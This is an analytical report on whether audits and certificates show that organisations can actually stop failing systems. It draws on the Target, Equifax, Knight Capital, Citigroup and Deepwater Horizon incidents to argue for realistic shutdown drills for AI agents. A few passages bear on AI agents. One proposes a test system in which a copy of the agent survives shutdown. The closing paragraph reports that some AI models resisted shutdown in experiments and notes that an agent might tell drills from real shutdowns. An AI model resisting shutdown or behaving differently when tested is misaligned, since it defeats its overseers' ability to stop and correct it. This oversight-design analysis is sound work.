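The best evidence in favor of management-system certificates comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing occupational health and safety, and the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required processes and procedures rather than results, so a factory could in principle have met it without reducing injuries.

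*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines private records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, with U.S. government data on injuries at individual workplaces. BSI, a British company that sells such certificates, says the certified group included roughly 300 establishments.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate what certification added, they paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each. If a certified factory went from 10 injuries a year to 7 while its uncertified match went from 11 to 10, the estimated effect would be two fewer injuries a year, the difference between a drop of three and a drop of one. From the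 actual data, they estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases serious enough for an employer to transfer a worker or restrict the job by 24 percent.

The method can still go wrong if a workplace makes other improvements, such as hiring a new safety manager, at the time it seeks certification. Even so, the evidence is stronger than any from the security studies, because the researchers took outcomes from official data instead of asking certificate holders how safe they felt, and followed the same workplaces before and after certification. Both findings are good news for a buyer, because certified workplaces were safer to begin with and then improved further.

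Injuries also suit this kind of standard unusually well. They are frequent enough that managers can see whether a new procedure is working and fix it if it isn't. Nobody is trying to cause them, whereas an attacker needs only one weak point and will keep looking for it. A company may go years without using an emergency stop, so it doesn't get the frequent feedback that makes injury prevention manageable.

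### From breach rates to stopping a system

Together, these studies support giving a certificate some weight, particularly when it covers specific technical controls or when independent data link it to better results. They don't establish that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lowers a company's breach rate, because none of them compared breach rates with and without one. The large benefits in the Israeli study and the British insurance data are uncertain, and the hospital study illustrates symbolic adoption more than it proves it.

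Even a clear link between certificates and breaches would leave much of the question about AI unanswered, because breach rates mainly measure prevention, while stop capability matters after prevention has failed. If two Israeli firms each handled one attack, and one shut it down in ten minutes and the other in three weeks, the survey would record the same answer for both. Insurance claims are slightly better evidence, since a quick stop may keep a loss too small to claim, but the absence of a claim could mean either that the firm stopped an attack quickly or that it never faced one.

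A good AI safety certificate might therefore mean that a supplier's system misbehaves less often. If a hospital had no other information, it would be sensible to choose a certified supplier over an uncertified one. But the hospital would also need to ask the supplier to demonstrate that it can stop the system, since a supplier whose system rarely misbehaves may have had very little practice at stopping it.

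## Why did compliant companies fail, and why did their audits not show it?

Two American cases help explain how a company can pass an audit and then fail at something the auditor was supposed to check. Breach rates don't explain this, but in both cases government investigators later compared the company's paperwork with what its staff had done. In late 2013, thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, a retail chain. In 2017, attackers copied personal data on 148 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau. Outside assessors had approved both companies' security. The intruders were active for weeks in both, so the cases show how each company went about stopping an attack already under way.

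### Target: an alarm without a response

Companies that take card payments must meet the card companies' Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). An outside assessor found Target compliant in September 2013. Attackers first entered its network on 12 November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff relied on press coverage and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own forensic investigation, so some details are uncertain.

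The attackers entered Target's network through Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that could log in to send bills and manage projects. They had apparently stolen Fazio's login with infected emails at least two months earlier. Once inside the network, they reached the cash registers by a route that nobody had publicly established, and installed a program that copied card data from each register's memory as customers paid. By 30 November, the program was running on most of the registers.

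Target's security software detected the attack while it was under way. Its antivirus software flagged suspicious activity on a server around 28 November. On 30 November, the attackers installed malware on that server to send the stolen data out of the network, and Target's FireEye intrusion detection software raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the attackers updated the malware on 2 and 3 December. The FireEye software could also delete malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, and the security team did not act on the alerts. Data began leaving the network on 2 December and kept leaving for about two weeks. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice called, and removed most of the malware on 15 December.

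Of the four stages of a stop, detection succeeded two days before any card data left Target's network, but the decision to act then took about two weeks. Confirmation also seems to have gone wrong. Target counted cards used in its stores up to 18 December as exposed, three days after it had removed most of the malware, which suggests that the first cleanup was incomplete.

The security team may have had an understandable reason for not acting on the FireEye alert. It carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee says staff may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. If only one alert in a thousand is a real attack, someone who dismisses every alert is right 99.9 percent of the time.

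On paper, Target was prepared for this situation. The version of PCI DSS then in force required merchants to keep designated staff on call around the clock for security alerts and to test their incident response plan at least once a year. Target's assessor must have accepted that the company did both. But a merchant could meet the testing requirement by having managers talk through an imaginary attack, which would not reveal whether the night shift opens its alerts.

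The contractor's login exposed a different gap. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. A former Target manager said the company rarely required this of minor contractors, which may have been within the rules because the billing system was not technically part of the payment network. In its annual report, Target wrote only that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". A merchant may limit the assessment to that portion if it isolates it from everything else. That isolation is then the merchant's most important control, because an intruder who gets past it can start from a system that no assessor has examined.

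### Equifax: a deadline, a blind spot and an ISO certificate

On 8 March 2017, Equifax received notice of a flaw in Apache Struts, a software package for building websites, together with the patch that fixed it. Its staff sent out an internal alert and had 48 hours to install the patch, according to *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, the trade association BIIA's summary of a MarketWatch story. Nobody patched the website where American consumers dispute errors in their credit files. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, about nine weeks after the deadline.

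Equifax checked for missing patches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019). (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.) But the company relied on a single scanning tool, which missed the flaw because it did not look in the right subdirectory. Anyone reviewing the paperwork that spring would have found a prompt alert, a clear deadline and a scan that showed no flaw in the website.

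Equifax also had equipment to inspect encrypted traffic for signs of theft. To read that traffic, the equipment needed a valid digital certificate, a small file that computers use to prove their identity and set up encrypted connections (unrelated to the certificates auditors issue). The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that Equifax had let more than 300 digital certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. One had been out of date for 19 months, so Equifax had been unable to see part of its traffic for more than a year before the attackers arrived. When staff renewed it on 29 July, they immediately noticed suspicious traffic from an address in China, according to Nextgov's *'Culture of cybersecurity complacency' blamed for 2017 Equifax hack* (2018). Equifax contained the attack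 the next day. The company disputed some of the facts in the House report but generally supported many of its recommendations.

Equifax contained the attack 78 days after the break-in, and 77 of those days passed before staff detected it. They then took about a day to decide and act, much faster than Target. Equifax would have scored well on a drill that began with someone announcing an intruder, because such a drill doesn't test detection.

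Meanwhile the attackers had read several hundred database tables. The Canadian investigators called the firewalls between the databases "glass walls". Equifax had configured them to let through a wide range of queries, including the attackers'.

Equifax held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate at the time. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada confirmed that this single certificate covered all of the company's sites, in more than 13 countries, and that Equifax had been listed as compliant since at least 2011. EY CertifyPoint, part of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, audited the company every year, so at least one audit fell within the 19 months when the traffic inspection was not working. After the breach, Equifax reported that the certificate had been suspended.

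Other firms tested Equifax's security over the same years and got very different results. In December 2015, outside testers ran a *penetration test*, an authorized simulated attack, and found that the company's external network did not meet its security objectives. A year later, they found it still inadequate, with some of the same problems. In July 2017, when the real attackers were already inside, a follow-up report showed that Equifax had only partly fixed certain high-risk weaknesses. In January 2016, an audit firm had rated Equifax's outer defenses at several locations, including Canada, below average for the financial technology industry. An internal audit had also found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities left unaddressed for at least 90 days, according to The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach*.

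For a year and a half before the breach, Equifax's test results contradicted its certificate. The tests were right, though this calls for some caution because testers also find serious problems at many large companies that then have an uneventful year, and those cases don't lead to government reports. Still, the Equifax testers had identified the weakness the attackers used, which was slow repair of known flaws.

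Equifax's own subsidiaries had reason not to rely on the certificate alone. Equifax Canada used it to judge whether its American parent was protecting Canadians' data, even though it had seen the test reports. The commissioner's office considers such reliance generally reasonable if a suitable body issued the certificate, the standard is appropriate, and there are no contrary signs. Equifax Canada met only the first two conditions. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2023), later found that the British subsidiary knew of serious patching problems at the parent and took no action.

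### Paper, practice and the missing test

| Control | On paper | In practice | Test that would have shown the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: malware alerts | Detection software in place; staff on call for alerts | Staff took no action on urgent alerts from 30 November | Plant harmless test malware unannounced and time its removal |
| Target: separation of the payment network | Assessor approved the payment portion | Attackers crossed into it after entering with a contractor's login | Authorized attack starting from a contractor's account |
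| Equifax: patching | Alert sent; 48 hours to install | Website unpatched nine weeks later | Try the published attack, in harmless form, on every public website |
| Equifax: traffic inspection | Policy of routine renewal | Digital certificate out of date for 19 months | Send fake customer records out and see whether an alarm sounds |
| Equifax: firewalls between databases | Firewalls installed | Queries passed through them | Query unrelated databases from the website's server |
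| Equifax: deletion of old records | Account data destroyed after one to five years, depending on type | No Canadian records deleted from the system since at least 2010 | Look up the oldest record |

The last of these tests takes one database query. Most of the others need a few skilled people and permission to run them on the live system, and the permission is usually harder to get.

An auditor visiting Equifax in 2016, before the breach, would have had a long list of controls and no way of knowing in advance which were broken. Suppose a company has 200 controls, 3 of them broken, and the auditor has time to test 20 properly. If she chooses at random, she has about a 27 percent chance of picking at least one broken control (1 − 0.9³). She would make better use of her time by testing an attack from start to finish. At Target, a tester who logged in as a contractor, tried to reach the registers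 and then tried to send fake card numbers out would have checked the login rules, the barriers inside the network, the alarms and the people watching them all at once.

A similar exercise for an AI agent would start with a harmless but plainly wrong action and end with a search for anything still running. It would expose a broken link between stages that checking each stage separately could miss.

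### What the auditors could not see

The Canadian investigators said EY CertifyPoint had substantial relevant expertise. If the auditors were competent, the explanation more likely lies in how companies and auditors arrange audits.

Both companies' assessments left out an important system. Equifax kept the card details of some Canadians who had paid by phone in a database that it had excluded from its annual PCI DSS certification, although the standard covers every system that handles card data. After the breach, a forensic firm found shortcomings in Equifax's compliance with the standard. Target may have set the scope of its assessment correctly, but that scope still left out the system through which the attackers came in.

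Auditors check only a sample of what is in scope. EY CertifyPoint visited only some of Equifax's sites each year, and it had not sampled the Toronto headquarters, where most of the Canadian subsidiary's security staff worked, since at least 2014. Random sampling alone can produce gaps like that. If an auditor visits 5 of a company's 30 sites at random each year, any given site has a 58 percent chance of going three years without a visit. A harder problem is that auditors usually draw the sample from a list the client supplies, so they will never pick a server the client has forgotten. Equifax could not give the Canadian investigators a network map detailed enough for them to analyze the breach fully, and it had trouble working out which databases the attackers could have reached. If an auditor had asked Equifax for a list of all its systems, the list would probably have left some out.

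Timing also explains some of these failures, but people rely on it too much as an excuse. An audit describes a company only on the days when the auditor looks, so Target's assessor could not have seen an intrusion that began later, in November. A company can also tighten its security before an audit and relax it afterward. But weaknesses often last much longer than the gap between audits. Auditors could have found Equifax's expired digital certificate and its backlog of unfixed flaws when they visited.

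Audits also depend on what auditors accept as evidence. Written evidence is quick to collect, easy to file and simple to defend if the audit is questioned later, but it tends to record only that a process started. Equifax's genuine patching alert did not show whether anyone had installed the patch. The company told the Canadian investigators that it trained its technical staff to handle shared files properly, but it could not produce any training materials. Auditors who ask for almost any proof beyond the policy itself will catch some of these failures, and those who ask to see the control working will catch more.

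### Testing the testers

Smaller online merchants usually fill in a questionnaire about their own security instead of being visited by an assessor. A scanning company approved by the payment card industry (PCI) also probes their website from outside every three months. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested six PCI scanning services on BuggyCart, a working online shop built for the study. The researchers could switch 35 security flaws related to the PCI standard on and off, so they knew in advance what each scan should find and could measure how much it missed.

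None of the six scanning companies fully followed the industry's own scanning guidelines, and scanners certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The flaws were deliberate and concerned requirements in the standard. Nobody hid them from the scanners, who could examine the shop directly.

The researchers then wrote a lighter scanning tool and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. It found that 86 percent, about 1,035 sites, had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status. A single violation may be hard to exploit, so thieves could not necessarily have robbed all of these sites, and a scan from outside can't establish what each merchant had written in its questionnaire. But if nearly all merchants are supposed to comply and most of them visibly don't, a customer learns very little from hearing that a particular shop does.

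BuggyCart suggests a way to check AI auditors. A regulator could give an audit firm a test system whose off switch has a known defect, such as a copy of the agent that survives the shutdown, and see whether the auditors find the defect. A firm that misses it has probably been reading procedures rather than trying them.

### An experiment with who pays the auditor

EY CertifyPoint belonged to the same firm as Equifax's financial auditor, which BIIA describes as a possible conflict of interest. There is no evidence that this changed what the auditors wrote. Such influence is almost impossible to prove from one case, because a mistake caused by a conflict of interest looks the same afterward as an honest one.

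*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoided that difficulty. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator to change these rules for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

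Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The researchers had the pollution measured independently and found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by sloppy measurement. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

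Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the researchers could rule out the explanation that the regulator had ended up with better auditors. They could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses, because these were introduced together. A government that adopted only central payment might therefore see much less improvement.

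How far this applies to AI depends on what the auditor reports. A measured time to stop is closer to a pollution reading, since a second team can repeat the drill and compare the results. Whether a shutdown procedure is "adequate" is a matter of opinion, and two honest auditors may disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would send licensed verifiers into the largest AI developers, each developer would still hire its own verifier. Simultaneous reports to the government and the threat of losing a license would put some of the pressure on verifiers that repeat measurements put on auditors in Gujarat, but verifiers would not be randomly assigned as those auditors were.

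### The accusations against Delve

A newer dispute concerns Delve, an American startup whose software helps firms quickly obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer accused Delve of producing reports without the evidence to support them. The writer alleged that Delve supplied ready-made records of meetings and tests that had never taken place, and drafted auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the customer.

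Delve denied this. It said that independent licensed auditors issue the compliance reports, and that what its accuser called fake evidence was a set of templates to help customers document their own processes. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April, which suggests that people took the accusations seriously but doesn't settle whether they are true.

Even on Delve's account, templates make compliance documents weaker evidence of real controls. They make compliance easier, which helps a small firm that has controls but no time to describe them, but they also make it easier for a firm with no controls to describe the same ones. If a convincing shutdown procedure once took a month of thought to write, having one at least showed that somebody had done that thinking, whereas a procedure supplied with the software shows only that the company bought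 it. A customer can get around this by asking for details a template can't contain, such as the date of the last shutdown, who carried it out and what went wrong.

### What a certificate promises

Defenders of certification reply that nobody promised it would prevent breaches. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing security risks, and a company that manages its risks well can still suffer a breach. Mark Begor, who became Equifax's chief executive after the breach, made a similar argument, telling critics that a breach "does not mean the company did not have a data security program", The Hill reported. Equifax did have one, and it told the Canadian investigators that it had tripled its spending on IT security between 2014 and 2017 and nearly doubled its security staff.

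This argument is correct as a reply to people who simply list breached companies. It works less well for Equifax, where investigators had evidence beyond the breach itself that the management process had broken down. Staff missed a deadline and nobody noticed. Tests found problems two years in a row, and the company fixed only some of them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the earlier tests had revealed practices that did not comply with ISO/IEC 27001. The certificate was therefore misleading even about whether the company had a working management process, which is the one thing its defenders agree it should show.

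Target's assessor has a better defense. The payment network may well have met the standard in September, and the worst failure was that people did not act on alerts one weekend. But the standard required a tested plan for responding to alerts, so a customer could fairly have expected somebody to respond.

In 2009, Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, defended PCI DSS by saying that investigators had yet to find a breached company that was compliant with the standard at the time of the breach. This may be evidence that the standard's requirements are useful, but it is poor evidence for the assessments, since many of those companies had passed one. If investigators always find after a breach that the company was not really compliant, customers can't use its compliant status beforehand to judge their risk.

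The Canadian investigators still recommended that Equifax Canada send them a detailed security audit report and a certification every two years for six years, from an appropriate outside auditor and covering all the Canadian personal information it was responsible for. This was a sensible use of certification because the regulator, rather than the company, set the scope and asked to see the auditor's findings as well as the certificate.

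### Controls that people practice

The two breaches suggest some features that distinguish controls a company practices from those it has only documented. Two failures can't prove that companies with these features do better, and only the Gujarat trial tested anything like them experimentally. These features are still more informative than the existence of a policy, and an outsider can ask about each of them.

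The first is a named owner. Equifax's rules on deleting old data gave the job to the "record owner". When Canadian investigators asked who that was for the Canadian records, neither the specialist in charge of the system's design nor the unit's chief information officer could tell them, and a compliance employee was not sure. The House Oversight Committee blamed a lack of clear lines of authority for the gap between the company's IT policies in general and what it carried out. For the payments agent, "the operations team may halt the system" has the same weakness. The policy needs to name a person on each shift, and that person needs to know they are responsible.

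People are more likely to notice that a control has stopped working if they use it every day. Nobody at Equifax relied on the traffic inspection day to day, so nobody noticed for 19 months that it had stopped working. An emergency stop is even easier to neglect, but engineers can use it whenever they take the agent down for a software update. They will then find out within weeks if a new supervisor program restarts the agent. Routine can also dull people's attention, as Target's alerts probably did, so daily use works better for the stop mechanism than for the alarm.

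A practiced control has also been tested on the real system, with methods that resemble the real problem. Equifax Canada ran internal penetration tests every year, but the testers used a narrow range of techniques and none of the tools that attackers use to exploit a weakness. The company could truthfully report that it had tested its systems, though the tests had little chance of finding much. A similarly weak test for an AI agent would be a shutdown drill on an idle copy, with no payments in the queue, no second instance and the right engineer already at her desk.

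Follow-up may reveal the most, because a failed test does no good if the company doesn't fix the fault. Equifax paid for good tests that correctly identified problems in 2015 and again in 2016, but it still had not finished the repairs in July 2017. A customer who wants to judge a supplier's ability to stop its system could ask for the last two drill reports instead of only the latest. If the first drill took 90 minutes because nobody could reach the finance director, the second report should name her deputy and show a shorter time.

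## What happened when other automated and hazardous systems had to be stopped?

Target and Equifax had to find and remove hidden intruders. Trading firms and oil companies have had to halt their own systems while those systems were doing damage, which is closer to the problem of stopping a runaway AI agent. Government investigators have reconstructed several of these emergencies almost minute by minute, in enough detail to see which stage of the stop failed. Investigators rarely write long reports about stops that worked, so these cases can't show how often stops fail.

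### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trading

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs began trading out of control, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

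The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

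Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market opened, SMARS processed 212 customer orders through the faulty code and filled them repeatedly. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

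When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

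Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This is a common and often sensible repair, but it activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the team had disconnected the program from the market first, a mistaken repair would have cost little. The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technology staff clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute, so a rule to disconnect after five minutes of unexplained trading would probably have prevented most of it.

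Halting the orders did not undo the trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion in unintended sales, and its loss came from those positions.

### What Knight had on paper

Knight was subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which took effect for most purposes in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to "establish, document, and maintain" risk controls. The controls must be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Each firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

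The rule therefore requires working mechanisms as well as documents. A firm-wide limit that blocks orders is a kind of automatic stop, decided in advance. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but nothing similar on SMARS.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A review like that will probably overlook missing controls, even if it can find broken ones. Knight later carried out periodic reviews under written procedures, but staff disagreed about whether some of these required them to evaluate a control or just note that it existed.

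In March 2012, less than five months before the incident, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, after eight senior employees had signed supporting ones. He believed he was certifying that the controls complied with the rule, but because of a drafting error the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC counted the wording as a violation. A correctly worded certificate would have been false, because the controls did not comply.

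The Knight case therefore suggests that a firm can sincerely certify its compliance and be wrong. It is poor evidence that firms can meet the rule and still fail to stop a system. The SEC took enforcement action after the loss, announcing a $12 million settlement in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

An outsider would have learned more from an earlier accident at Knight than from the certificate. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and one of its desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders unchecked.

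### Kill switches in the trading rules

European regulators' draft standard *RTS 6* (2015) called on algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality" for withdrawing all or some of their orders. The UK kept the final version after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, it requires an effective kill switch that withdraws unexecuted orders immediately, along with stress tests and an annual self-assessment. A companion draft, *RTS 7* (2015), provided for kill functions at exchanges too, which would let someone outside the trading firm stop its orders.

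The rules are less strict about proving that these controls work. The RTS 7 draft let an exchange accept a member's declaration that it had tested its algorithms against disorderly trading, without checking the outcome. The stress tests in RTS 6 mainly show whether a system can keep running under heavy load. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists a change to "kill switch logic" among those after which a firm should consider retesting, but the briefing is not binding.

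British supervisors also still rely heavily on paperwork. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) drew on self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents from ten trading firms, along with data requests and meetings. It found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, though some had skipped parts of the standard in their self-assessments. The published findings do not mention kill switches. The regulator obtained attestations (formal assurances) from two of the firms. It had made no further data requests by September 2025, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

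### Citigroup: blocks that held and warnings that didn't

ESMA's briefing drew on a review that followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices on 2 May 2022. Just before prices fell across several European markets that day, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The field the trader used to check the total relied on a price feed that was down, and the software replaced the missing price with −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

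The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Canceled by blocks that a trader cannot override | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the rest | $1.4 billion |

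The warnings that depended on a person's judgment did much worse. A pop-up listed 711 of them, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override, then clicked "OK" on a second box that showed a total of about $196 billion. One of the 711 warnings should have given the value of the whole order, but because market data was missing, it showed only a message that the figure could not be found.

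Citigroup's New York desk had blocked such orders above a set total value since 2013, but the equivalent control in London only gave a warning. New York's $4 billion limit would have canceled the entire order, and Citigroup introduced the same limit in London 11 days after the incident.

The first shares went on sale at 08:56:40. At 09:07, the trader noticed an unexpected position, found the mistake and, "after several attempts", canceled the order at 09:10:30. Detection took about ten minutes, and decision and execution together about three and a half. Two teams that were supposed to watch for such orders did not help. Staff covering for one team received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none on. Meanwhile, they phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email about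 the problem 20 minutes after the trader fixed it, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss, partly because its algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. By the time the trader intervened, it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it received. An AI operator could get similar protection by limiting how fast an agent can spend money or delete files, which would give people more time to stop it.

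The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a runaway order at the same business a year earlier. (The authority supervises the safety of British banks and large investment firms.) In May 2021, an exchange noticed at 14:27 that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one client. An IT team at Citigroup got approval from a trading desk and canceled the original order by 14:45, after the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, that would take about half an hour, so the problem probably began about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitors missed it because the alert depended on a control against duplicate orders, which a software bug had turned off.

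Citigroup's internal audits were more useful as warnings than Knight's certificate. Auditors rated 79 percent of the controls they tested in the trader's business area as effective in June 2018, but only 61 percent in November 2020. In another 2020 audit, they found that managers of nearby desks did not monitor how traders overrode warnings, and said that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. In 2018, auditors also warned that problems in electronic trading could leave the firm unable to effectively monitor when its kill switch was activated. Citigroup fixed most of the issues its auditors raised, but not all of them in time.

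These audits suggest that documents can be informative when they report test results for each control, though a customer would not normally see such documents. The audits also had a gap, as the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that Citigroup tested its algorithms one system at a time and did not follow an order through all the systems. In 2024, the two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

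### Deepwater Horizon: an emergency device with hidden faults

Citigroup's trader had a cancel button that eventually worked, but the emergency device on the Deepwater Horizon was faulty. The contractor Transocean ran the rig for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well and exploded, killing 11 people.

A *blowout preventer* is a stack of valves, seals and cutting blades that sits on top of a well, here on the seabed. The crew could close it from the rig. If an explosion cut the power, communications and hydraulic lines, an automatic "deadman" function was supposed to close a pair of blades that would cut the drillpipe and seal the well. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could do this alone.

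Both pods had wiring faults, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The blue pod could not work because its fault had drained a battery before the accident. In the yellow pod, a crucial valve had two electric coils, either of which could open it. The miswired coils worked against each other, so the valve stayed shut when both had power. The board concluded that the valve probably opened that night, but only because a second battery had also run down and left one coil without power.

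Even then, the blades failed to seal the well because the drillpipe had buckled and was off-center. The board thinks the crew most likely caused the buckling by closing another part of the preventer, which briefly stopped the flow but created a large pressure difference around the pipe. Other investigators have proposed different sequences of events.

Crews tested the preventer's everyday parts weekly. They could comply with the rules by closing the blades at low pressure, but the deadman function closed them at high pressure through a different valve, the one with the wiring fault. Passing the weekly test therefore did not show that this valve worked. No U.S. rule at the time required a test of the deadman function. A 2003 study for the offshore regulator had warned that the first sign of a fault in such a system would be its failure in an emergency.

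Even a test of the whole deadman function might have missed the faults. If the crew had cut the power and hydraulic supply while the blue pod's batteries were still good, that pod could have closed the blades, and the crew would have recorded a pass without learning that the yellow pod was faulty. The board found the same weakness in a test that the industry adopted after the disaster. The manufacturer's procedures would have caught both faults, because they tested each pod's computers separately and tested the valve with both coils powered. The board found no record that anyone had tested the miswired valves this way.

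The board had seen a similar problem at BP's Texas City refinery, where a high-level alarm did not sound on the day of an explosion in 2005. Technicians had checked the alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. Raising the liquid level would have been a more realistic test and could have exposed a defect in the float.

The equivalent mistake with an AI agent that has two off switches would be to press both at once and record that the agent stopped. Test coverage determines how many faults a drill can reveal, but even one drill is more informative if the operator tries each switch separately.

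### Where each stop failed

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Staff ignored 97 emails but saw the positions at the open | No guidance on when to disconnect | Attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers | No check of orders leaving the program against orders entering it |
| Citigroup, 2021 | The exchange noticed first | IT team needed a trading desk's approval | Cancellation worked | Canceling the original order ended the rest |
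| Citigroup, 2022 | Trader noticed after ten minutes; monitoring teams did not | Trader acted at once | Several attempts to cancel | A monitoring team was still following up hours later |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Crew responded about 50 minutes after oil and gas began entering the well | Crew then tried to close the preventer | First seal leaked; blades closed on a buckled pipe | Well still flowing two days later |

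Better documentation would have helped with some of these failures. The SEC judged that a written rule requiring a second person to check the new code could have prevented Knight's disaster, and a rule on when to disconnect would have shortened it. But documentation could not have repaired the valve on the blowout preventer or revealed that Citigroup's monitoring software filtered out important alerts. Someone had to test the valve and the software under conditions close to a real emergency.

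The automatic blocks at Citigroup are the clearest success among the table's four cases. They worked because someone had decided in advance what the system must not do. Such limits are easier to set for trading, where they can be dollar figures, than for an AI agent that writes emails or changes computer code. The payments agent falls in between, because its owner could easily cap total payments per hour but would find it harder to write a rule that catches every wrong payment.

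### How far the comparison carries to AI

None of these systems reacted to being stopped. Knight's program kept trading because of a coding fault, and would have done so whether or not anyone was trying to shut it down. A successful drill on a trading program is therefore good evidence that the next stop will work, as long as nobody changes the software. An AI agent may react to a shutdown attempt, and some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so a successful drill is weaker evidence for an agent that can tell a drill from a real shutdown.

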